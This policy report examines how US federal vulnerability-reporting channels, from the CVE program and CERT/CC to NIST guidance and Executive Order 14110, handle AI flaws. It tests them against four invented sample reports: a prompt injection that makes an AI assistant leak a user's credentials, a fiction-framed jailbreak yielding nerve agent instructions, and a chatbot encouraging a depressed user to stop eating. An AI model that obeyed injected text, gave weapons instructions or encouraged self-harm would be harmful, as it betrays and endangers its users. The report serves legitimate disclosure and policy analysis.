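# How the US Federal Government Has Handled Reports of AI Flaws, from the 2023 Executive Order to the 2025 AI Action Plan

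## AI flaws and the federal channels for reporting vulnerabilities

Outsiders find many of the vulnerabilities in software, and a vulnerability does less damage if its finder can tell the right people before an attacker notices it. The US government has funded organizations to take these reports since 1988, when the Pentagon's research agency founded the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. That team is now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The government also sponsors the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and a federal law protects companies that warn each other about attacks.

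The federal channels for reporting vulnerabilities only partly fit AI flaws, meaning any defects in an AI system that someone might report. Some AI flaws are conventional security vulnerabilities. Others are harmful model behavior, meaning outputs or actions by a model that hurt people or break its developer's rules, whether or not any computer system is breached. Between October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and December 2026, federal bodies wrote guidance, drew up a playbook, planned a sharing center and set rules for the AI they buy. The question for each step is whether it allowed for reports of harmful model behavior or only of security vulnerabilities, and whether that changed when President Trump took office in January 2025.

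The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance and runs the National Vulnerability Database. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), protects civilian federal networks and helps critical infrastructure operators protect theirs. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST after the 2023 order and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It tests advanced models and writes guidance on them.

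### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability sharing"

The phrase can mean passing on reports of flaws in AI systems, such as a chatbot that gives away its users' passwords. It can also mean warning others about attacks that use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails, even if the target is a payroll system with no AI in it. And it can mean reporting flaws that somebody found in ordinary software with the help of AI.

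AI-assisted discovery is already adding to the load on federal channels. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program is the public catalog of known flaws in software and other products. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that the program had published over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and that AI had contributed to the increase. In its guidance, the program asks people who use AI to find flaws to also use it to judge whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations, and not to assign a CVE number if only an unsupported configuration would expose the flaw. A memory error needs the same patch whether a language model or a person found it, so more reports of this kind don't show that a channel would accept a report about a chatbot.

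### Four sample reports

Four invented reports, A to D, give every channel the same test.

- **A.** Someone has planted malicious code in a software package that AI developers download, and the code copies their access keys.
- **B.** An email with a hidden instruction causes an AI assistant to send the mailbox owner's login credentials to a stranger. This is a prompt injection: text placed in a model's input so that an application follows the attacker's instructions and not its owner's.
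- **C.** A user dresses up a request as fiction and gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. This is a jailbreak: input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.
- **D.** Over several weeks a companion chatbot encourages a depressed user to stop eating. Nobody attacked or tricked it.

NIST's glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The CVE program applies a narrower test. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA's summary, the weakness must break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. That happens when a secret gets out, someone alters data or code without permission, or the system stops working.

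Report A passes both tests because the attacker altered code and stole keys. It does not matter that the victims build AI. In a well-known precedent outside AI, Red Hat assigned a CVE number in March 2024 to a backdoor that someone had planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

Report B passes too, and the catalog has a close match. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, reproduces a CVE record of a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The finder reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty program. It has a medium severity rating of 6.4 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group on AI has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products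 should get CVE numbers. It covers prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group thought most of the trouble arises in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

People who work with these definitions disagree about Report C. NIST's wording can be read to cover a jailbreak, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse dangerous requests resembles an internal control, and a user who gets around it resembles a threat source. CERT/CC lists three definitions from NIST's glossary, and one includes the phrase "exploitation or misuse", which fits Report C fairly well. NVIDIA takes the opposite view, arguing that adversarial prompts resemble vulnerabilities but fall outside the CVE definition, and that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the software around a model. NVIDIA sells products on both sides of this distinction, but other companies make the same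 one. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its rules on CVE numbers, though it still calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through other channels. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalog of types of weakness, likewise warns in guidance reproduced by CIRCL that jailbreaking may have a different root cause from the faulty prompt construction behind some prompt injections.

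The disagreement is about whether a rule limiting what a model may say is a security control. If it is, a jailbreak is a security failure. If the rule is closer to a content policy, security has not failed in C, because the servers still run, the data are intact, and the user has seen no one else's secrets. NIST's draft guidance gave weak safeguards a separate name, "model flaws", which lets people report them without deciding whether the rule is a security control.

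Report D does not qualify because it describes no security failure. The chatbot was available, its data stayed private and nobody tampered with it. The lack of an attacker would not rule D out by itself, because NIST's risk guidance counts human error and natural disasters as threat sources, and its definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that such a source could "trigger". CISA's working definition of an AI incident, from January 2025, is also based on availability, confidentiality and integrity, so it excludes D too.

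It remains uncertain how well AI flaws fit the catalog, even when they have a clear security element. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) started from the premise that the program's readiness for AI flaws was unclear, and used a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. Report A would fall under AI supply chain and Report B probably under adversarial AI.

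### How an ordinary software flaw travels

Most reports follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, and publication comes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the coordinator's role as gathering information from finders, arranging to share it with others who should have it, and disclosing the flaw and its remedies to the public and others.

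The person who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor first. Many vendors publish a disclosure policy that tells researchers where to send a report and what testing they may do. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written jointly with the National Security Agency and three foreign partners, recommends that the policy also promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two or three business days, then judge the flaw's severity, write a fix and let the finder check the fix. This is advice for private vendors in the United States, and a binding directive requires only civilian federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy.

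In the guide, CISA and its partners recommend that vendors keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them. This matters for report D because a person harmed by a chatbot, or their family, would probably write to customer support.

If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time. If it accepts a case, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. During those weeks it helps the vendor develop and test a patch if necessary, and it alerts "downstream" vendors, whose own products contain the faulty one. If a vendor stays silent, CERT/CC sends a reminder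 and then normally publishes anyway. The vendor and the finder usually see a draft of the notice one or two weeks before publication. The finder remains free to publish alone at any time.

The 45-day deadline is a compromise. CERT/CC considers it already tough for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help, though it may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw. CISA and its partners warn that during a long embargo, attackers may discover the flaw independently or a participant may leak it.

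CISA also coordinates cases for products ranging from office software to medical devices and industrial control systems, and CERT/CC forwards it reports about US government websites. In *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*, Bean (2026), who leads the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA in this work, lists three ways cases begin: a finder or vendor reports a flaw directly, the team picks one up from open sources, or CISA's own analysis finds one. The team checks CVE entries and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, then opens a case, and an analyst connects the vendor with the researcher.

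Before publication the flaw usually gets a CVE number, so that vendors, customers and security tools can refer to it by the same name. CVE Numbering Authorities assign these numbers, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. If the vendor is not a numbering authority, CERT/CC can assign a number in the cases it handles. CISA sponsors the CVE Program. The nonprofit MITRE is the program's secretariat and takes requests from finders as a numbering authority of last resort. Starks recalled that the contract for the program nearly ended in 2025 before a last-minute reprieve. On the agreed day the vendor, the finder and the coordinator can each publish an advisory. The body that assigned the number sends a record to the CVE List, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database publishes an entry for it.

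The numbering system has a gap that particularly affects AI products. OpenAI, a numbering authority, generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. Most people use chatbots on the developer's servers, so a report like B could describe a real vulnerability in a hosted assistant and lead to a fix, yet never appear in the public catalog.

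### Sharing warnings, and the law that protects it

Coordinated disclosure aims to get flaws fixed. Many companies also join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to learn about attacks under way against similar firms. These member bodies, each usually serving one industry, gather threat reports and circulate warnings and advice on defense. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* traces the model to a May 1998 presidential directive and describes ISACs as private-sector bodies controlled by their members and usually run by nonprofit companies. Most deal with physical threats as well as cyberattacks. The National Council of ISACs, formed in 2003, brings together 28 organizations. The July 2025 AI Action Plan told DHS to establish an ISAC for AI.

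A company may hesitate to share a warning if the information could be used in a lawsuit or by a regulator. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses that fear. It bars lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving information in line with its rules, and it exempts what they share with the government from release under public-records laws. It also stops regulators from using that information to take action against a company's lawful activities, although the information may inform new rules on cybersecurity. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress later revived it for limited periods.

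These protections cover "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, an attack method, a security vulnerability or the harm from an incident. A defensive measure is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The company must share this information for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

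Technical details of the malicious package in A and the hidden instruction in B would ordinarily qualify. The same dispute over C arises under the Act, which defines a vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control, and a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, which is one way to describe a jailbreak. D involves no cybersecurity threat, so a company that shared the chatbot's transcripts with a competitor or an agency as a warning could not rely on the Act.

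### Main dates

- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces AISI.
- **July 2024:** NIST publishes the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of AI models.
- **January 14, 2025:** CISA publishes its playbook for sharing AI security information.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
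- **June 2025:** AISI becomes CAISI, and President Trump signs a cybersecurity order with a provision on AI vulnerabilities.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **December 2025:** The White House budget office issues rules for agencies that buy large language models.
- **July 15, 2026:** CISA and its partners publish their guide to coordinated disclosure.
- **September 23, 2026:** CISA publishes its plan to improve the quality of CVE records.
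- **By December 2026:** The White House has issued a clearinghouse order and has an AI task force at work.

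## What Executive Order 14110 asked developers and agencies to report

Three provisions of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set up a regular flow of information about AI flaws. Companies building the largest models had to send test results to the Commerce Department, agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to send yearly risk assessments to DHS, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to start a program for capturing clinical errors caused by AI.

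### A broad definition of a flaw

The order comes closest to defining a flaw in its definition of AI red-teaming, which it describes as organized testing to find a system's "flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by a dedicated team that behaves like an attacker. Its examples of these are "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen or undesirable behavior, limitations, and risks from misuse.

The order's definition of a flaw is much wider than a security definition. A hiring model that marks down applications from women, for example, might leak no secrets, run unaltered code and never go offline. It would then not count as a vulnerability under the CVE program's test of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but under the order its output is a flaw that a red team should find. Reports B and C also fit the order's definition, and Report D fits it in two ways, as a harmful output and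 as undesirable behavior. Report A is the clearest vulnerability in security terms, but it fits the order's definition a little less neatly because the poisoned package doesn't have to contain any AI. The package counts once a developer has built it into an AI system.

But the definition described a kind of test and gave people outside the company nowhere to send a report. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, but the order did not require them to do so.

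### Developers' reports to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, such as making it refuse dangerous requests.

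The order used computing power as a stand-in for such abilities, which are hard to predict before training. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall well short of the maximum.

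Companies had to report on their training plans, on who held the model weights, on the security protecting both, and on the results of red-team tests along with any fixes. Only the test results concern flaws in the model itself. The order told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report on tests based on it. In the meantime they had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

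- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation.

The interim list is narrower than the red-teaming definition because it covers only dangerous abilities. These are not always flaws, since a model that finds software vulnerabilities may be working as its developer intended. The list omits discriminatory outputs. It also omits chemical weapons, so a company whose testers obtained the nerve agent instructions in Report C had no explicit duty under the list to report them. Other provisions partly made up for this omission. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could produce outputs that represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and DHS had to study how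 people might misuse AI to make such weapons and report to the President.

The Commerce Department assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is better known for export controls, to collect the reports. On January 26, 2024, just within the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

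Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to supply anything missing and seven to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS. BIS left biological models to a separate survey and raised the networking speed threshold for a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

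BIS also added a subject that the order did not list, "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models or about risks to national security. This would have let it ask about a nerve agent jailbreak, a prompt injection, and perhaps even a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Companies would have had to answer such questions, but the proposal did not require them to report problems that BIS had not asked about.

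The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President collect information on whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS reasoned that makers of weapons and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products. The government therefore needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and what adversaries might do with them.

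The same law bars publication of the reports unless the President decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. BIS planned to use the reports to decide whether to invest in the defense industry or act against dangerous capabilities. The proposal contains no step for warning other developers, so if a company told BIS about a jailbreak that also worked on its competitors' models, the competitors would not necessarily hear of it. By contrast, CERT/CC tries to alert every vendor affected by a shared flaw.

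The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order three months later. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal.

### Yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure

Section 4.3 covered AI in systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. Within 90 days, and then at least once a year, the federal agencies responsible for each sector had to send DHS an assessment of how AI might make these systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They coordinated with CISA, which looked for risks common to several sectors.

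GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, describes the three kinds of risk that CISA asked the agencies to consider: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The third kind includes failures without an attacker, such as when a program that balances a power grid responds wrongly to a heat wave and cuts off power to a city. The assessments therefore went beyond ordinary vulnerability reporting, though only for AI in critical infrastructure.

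Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments by the January 2024 deadline, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO found that only one assessment estimated the likelihood of any of its risks, and none rated the level of risk by combining likelihood with the severity of the potential harm. All but one suggested ways to reduce risk, but ten did not link those measures to specific risks. Agencies blamed the gaps on the 90-day deadline, the pace of change in AI, and a DHS template that did not cover some of the missing information.

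CISA analyzed the agencies' assessments together, and DHS drew on that analysis in the safety and security guidelines it published for infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. The guidelines gave general advice, such as checking the data behind a model and having people monitor automated processes. An assessment describes what could go wrong across a sector, so an engineer who found a specific fault in a control system would still have needed to report it to the vendor or to CISA.

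The order also told the Defense Department and DHS to try using AI to find vulnerabilities in government software and to report the results to the President's national security adviser. These reports would cover ordinary software flaws that AI helped find.

### The program for clinical errors

Section 8 contained the order's only plan for collecting reports of individual harm from AI. It gave HHS 365 days to establish an AI safety program with patient safety organizations, which gather and analyze reports of medical errors from hospitals and other providers. The program would create a common method for identifying clinical errors caused by AI. It would also write specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients, caregivers or others, including through bias or discrimination.

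HHS was then supposed to analyze the data, develop recommendations for avoiding the harms, and send them to healthcare providers and other "appropriate stakeholders". The program would have covered harms even when there was no attacker or security failure, for example if a hospital's AI tool missed signs of sepsis more often in Black patients than in white patients and some of them were harmed. The order did not name developers as recipients of the recommendations, though HHS could have included them.

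HHS assigned the work to its Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which oversees patient safety organizations. The agency was still asking for advice when the deadline passed at the end of October 2024. The Federal Register's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024) invited the public to an online meeting on November 15 to discuss how to carry out the order and give "input on the future of the program". The agenda included AI-related findings from an existing national database of patient safety reports, so AHRQ had begun some of the work. It is unclear whether the planned repository ever held any reports.

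Even a finished program would have depended on a weak reporting system. Providers choose whether to work with a patient safety organization, and federal law keeps what they submit confidential so that they can be candid. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the HHS inspector general, found that some hospitals still feared lawsuits or punishment. In 2022, only three of the 44 organizations that worked with hospitals sent data to the national database. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, but one organization told the inspectors that it collected 500,000 a year.

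Most of the five organizations the inspectors interviewed did not accept reports from patients, partly because the organizations were unsure whether the law's confidentiality protections would apply. Hospitals fail to record about half of the harm patients suffer, according to earlier work that HHS OIG cites. Recognizing that an AI tool contributed to an error may be even harder.

### How the four sample reports would have fared

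None of the three channels was designed for independent researchers or ordinary users. The table shows what would have happened if the information had first reached someone who could report it.

| Sample report | Developers' reports to Commerce | Infrastructure assessments | Clinical-error program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Poisoned software package | Companies described their defenses, with no explicit duty to report an attack | Only as a general risk to a sector | Only if it led to a clinical error |
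| **B.** Prompt injection that leaks credentials | Possible if the developer's own red team found it, though not on the interim list | Only as a general risk to a sector | Only if it led to a clinical error |
| **C.** Jailbreak that yields nerve agent instructions | Possible if the developer's own red team found it, though the interim list covered only biological weapons | Possible as a way for attackers to use AI | No |
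| **D.** Companion chatbot that encourages self-starvation | No explicit duty, although the harm fits the red-teaming definition | No | No, unless a healthcare provider had deployed the chatbot |

Reports A and B could still go through the ordinary channels for software vulnerabilities, which the order left in place. Report C might have reached the government if a large developer found the jailbreak in its own tests, but the developer had no clear duty to tell the government about a jailbreak that an outside researcher found.

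D shows that the reporting duties covered much less than the definition. A red team that followed the order's wording would treat the chatbot's encouragement as a flaw, but the family of the person it harmed could not use any of the three channels to report it. The clinical program comes closest to covering the case, because hospital staff could have reported the harm as a clinical error if their hospital had offered the same chatbot to patients with eating disorders.

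### What ended and what remained

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which rescinded a long list of Biden-era orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which set a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. It required the President's advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

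The revocation ended the instruction to collect developers' test results. BIS had completed its survey a year earlier, and the answers remain confidential. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later President could order similar reports without new legislation.

The yearly duty to assess AI risks to infrastructure ended just before the second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025. The first round was complete, and DHS had already published its guidelines. A 2021 defense law separately requires the responsible agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but not to report on AI every year. GAO had recommended that DHS improve its template for the AI assessments, and DHS had agreed to do so by March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open. DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy and set a new target of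 March 2027.

HHS lost its instruction to build the clinical-error program. Fierce Biotech's report on the revocation mentioned the department's task of recording unsafe uses of AI in healthcare. The patient safety organizations survived because Congress had created their program in 2005, and a hospital can still choose to report an AI error to one of them. But HHS announced in March 2025 that it would merge AHRQ, the agency in charge of that program, into a new Office of Strategy, and Healthbeat's *What's lost* (2025) reported that cuts had eliminated the AHRQ office that funds outside researchers.

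HHS did finish one related task, a strategic plan on AI in health. The order had asked that the plan include ways to monitor the safety of AI tools in use and to tell regulators, developers and users about changes to them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), HHS released the plan on January 10, 2025, ten days before the order was revoked. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that inaccurate or biased AI can harm patients, but it opens with a disclaimer that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. HHS has since issued another AI strategy, in line with Trump's AI orders and the AI Action Plan.

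### The dispute over the revocation

Trump mainly argued that the Biden order burdened AI developers and held back innovation. The order revoking it opens with broader complaints, including an attack on diversity, equity and inclusion programs. That attack was relevant to AI because the Biden order made equity and civil rights one of its guiding principles and treated discriminatory outputs as flaws.

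The paperwork for the proposed rule looks light by BIS's own estimate of 5,000 hours a year across all companies. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, all with ample resources, were above the thresholds. Divided among 15 companies, the total is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. However, the estimate came from the agency that wanted the information, and BIS expected the number of companies to grow.

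Critics raised stronger objections than the paperwork burden. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a better-designed model can match an older one with far less training, and a very large model may be harmless. Critics also worried about keeping the reported information secret. BIS acknowledged that it was "extremely sensitive", and a single government store of it would attract spies. Whether Congress meant a law on defense production to cover safety tests of commercial chatbots is also a fair legal question.

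The best argument for keeping the duty was that it did not depend on a company's goodwill. A developer that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon has commercial reasons to keep quiet, but the order required it to tell the government. It is hard to judge how much this achieved, because the survey answers are secret and outsiders cannot see what BIS did with them.

None of these objections applies strongly to the other two channels. Federal agencies had to do the work of the infrastructure assessments, and hospitals would have joined the clinical program voluntarily, so relieving developers did not require ending either one. The clinical program was also the only part of the order designed to collect reports of people whom AI had harmed.

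## NIST's guidance on AI incidents and model flaws

Between January 2024 and March 2025, NIST published three sets of guidance on what can go wrong with AI systems. The Generative AI Profile covers incidents in which AI harms people. A taxonomy classifies attacks on AI systems. Draft guidelines known as AI 800-1 cover the misuse of powerful models and contain the most detailed advice of the three on reporting flaws. Executive Order 14110 commissioned the profile and the draft guidelines. The guidance is all voluntary, and none of it creates a federal office that takes reports.

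### AI incidents in the Generative AI Profile

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for organizations to identify and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. In July 2024 it published a companion on generative AI with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), so people usually call the companion the Generative AI Profile. It describes 12 risks and suggests ways to manage them. Only one is called information security, and the others cover problems such as confident false statements, biased output, recommendations to self-harm and "emotional entanglement" with an AI system.

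NIST defines an AI incident broadly, as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, property, communities or the environment. It can also be a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, such as those of workers. An incident may affect one person or build up over many cases, as when a system discriminates against a whole group.

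An incident can occur without anyone attacking the system. Report D therefore qualifies if the chatbot's encouragement contributed to harming the user, although CISA's security-based definition of January 2025 excludes it. Report C may not qualify. If the user does nothing with the nerve agent instructions, the jailbreak has exposed a weakness in the model but has not yet contributed to any of the listed harms. NIST partly covers such cases by suggesting that organizations also track errors and near misses.

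Most of the suggested actions concern what an organization does internally. NIST suggests that organizations set the minimum contents of an incident report, such as an identification number, the name of the person reporting, the system involved, the date, a description, the effects and the people affected. After an incident, staff should look for the root cause, check whether they followed the response plan, and revise the plan if it fell short. The organization should also decide in advance what would justify switching a system off.

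NIST also suggests giving users a way to send feedback, with thorough instructions and a means of recourse. It suggests using their reports of problematic content when updating the system. If the developer of the chatbot in Report D followed this advice, the user's family would have somewhere to write, and staff would evaluate the complaint. NIST also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe their organization is breaking the law or creating a specific, well-supported risk to public safety.

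For telling people outside the organization about incidents, NIST gives five examples of places to use:

- the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, a community project that records failures of AI systems
- the CVE catalog
- the National Vulnerability Database
- the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

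The US government backs only the CVE catalog and the National Vulnerability Database, both of which are for security vulnerabilities. Reports A and B belong in them, but Report C may not, and Report D does not. Anyone who wanted a public record of Report D would have to use one of the other databases, none of which can require a developer to respond.

NIST acknowledged that formal channels for reporting and documenting AI incidents "do not currently exist". It added that the public databases decide case by case what to track, some of them based on the amount of media coverage. Harm that takes place in private conversations could easily go unrecorded unless a journalist wrote about it or a family sued.

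NIST reminds organizations to meet the legal duties to report incidents that already exist in some industries. Its examples are the rules requiring companies to report medical privacy breaches and automated vehicle crashes to federal agencies. It gives no comparable example for chatbots. Beyond these duties, it suggests only that organizations consider writing guidelines for public incident reporting that set out who is responsible for what.

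### Jailbreaks in the taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In the January 2024 edition, NIST grouped attacks on predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, by whether the attacker tries to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. These are close to the three guarantees in the CVE program's test. The edition also listed "abuse" as a type of attack found only in generative AI.

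The March 2025 edition includes jailbreaks in the taxonomy. For generative AI, NIST (2025) lists a fourth attacker aim, "misuse enablement", alongside the usual three. An attacker with this aim tries to get around the owner's technical restrictions on the system, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could hurt others. The restrictions may be standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, or training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Attackers can get around them by jailbreaking the model or by retraining it until it stops refusing. NIST's online summary of the taxonomy now lists "misuse" attacks where the 2024 edition listed "abuse".

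NIST justifies the category by pointing out that the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse. For example, someone might present a request as part of a fictional story to get a nerve agent recipe or a scam email. An analyst can classify the technique without deciding what a model should refuse to produce, which avoids part of the dispute over whether a safeguard is a security control or a content policy.

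The taxonomy does not settle the dispute, though. NIST made misuse a separate category and did not treat every jailbreak as a breach of integrity, so a company that shares NVIDIA's view could accept the whole taxonomy and still refuse to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks.

Report B fits the taxonomy better, as an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. NIST explains that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an assistant summarizing an email may treat a sentence in the email as a command. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a web form.

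Report A falls mostly outside the taxonomy. NIST recognizes that AI developers rely on other people's software and inherit its risks, but it leaves attacks that resemble traditional hacking to existing cybersecurity guidance. The taxonomy would cover an attack that planted false examples in a model's training data, but stealing access keys through a poisoned software package would not require exploiting anything particular to AI.

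Report D is out of scope because NIST excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The 2024 edition also excluded unintentional flaws and biases.

The taxonomy provides terms for describing attacks, not instructions for reporting them. NIST notes that nobody has mathematical proofs of security for the machine learning methods in wide use, and that developers adopt many defenses simply because they appear to work. A developer who learns of a jailbreak may block one version of it and leave similar ones open. Such partial fixes make it harder for anyone writing reporting instructions to decide when a flaw should be made public.

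### What draft AI 800-1 counts as a flaw

AISI wrote AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, mainly for companies that develop dual-use foundation models, the powerful general-purpose models covered by the 2023 order. NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and the second on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office.

Both drafts address misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Examples include making chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and generating sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The recommendations begin with forecasting a model's abilities before training and end with publishing information about how the developer manages its risks.

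In the second draft, NIST defines model flaws as "issues in a model that could lead to misuse risk". Its examples are security vulnerabilities and "other model safety issues, including weaknesses in model safeguards". Under this definition, the jailbreak in Report C is a flaw whether or not it is also a security vulnerability. NIST also says that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone reframes the request or adds text to it, which is the weakness this jailbreak exploits.

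NIST also distinguishes between "unauthorized access", such as breaking into a company's servers to steal a model, and "unauthorized use" by people who have legitimate access. It gives jailbreaking as an example of unauthorized use. This distinction helps explain C, where the user was allowed to use the chatbot but not to get nerve agent instructions from it.

The definition leaves out problems that create no risk of deliberate misuse. NIST states in a footnote that the guidelines do not cover accidental harms to public safety. The first draft also excluded these harms, along with bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The second draft no longer lists those last three, but they would still count only if they could help someone deliberately misuse a model.

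### How a report about a jailbreak would travel

Suppose a university researcher discovers the jailbreak in Report C, and the developer follows the second draft.

The researcher would start with the developer's disclosure policy. In Practice 6.4, NIST recommends that developers publish a policy explaining how people should share model flaws with the company and the public, and how the company will respond. NIST borrows the term "vulnerability disclosure policy" from software security but applies it to all model flaws. It cites Cattell and colleagues' *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which argues for extending coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities, as further reading. Its example of the practice is a 2023 paper in which Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from language models already in public use.

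The same practice includes a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people for certain research. To test a model's safeguards, researchers have to ask it for forbidden information, which may violate the company's terms of service. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue. NIST recommends promising to do neither if the researcher acts in good faith and follows the disclosure policy. It also recommends that developers consider giving vetted outsiders access to versions of a model with fewer safeguards, so they can study what it could do if the safeguards failed.

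In this practice, NIST suggests no deadline comparable to CERT/CC's usual 45 days. Under AI 800-1, each developer would decide how long it could take and when the researcher could publish. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST advises developers to consider whether they will learn of a way around their safeguards before or after the public does, and whether they could fix it quickly.

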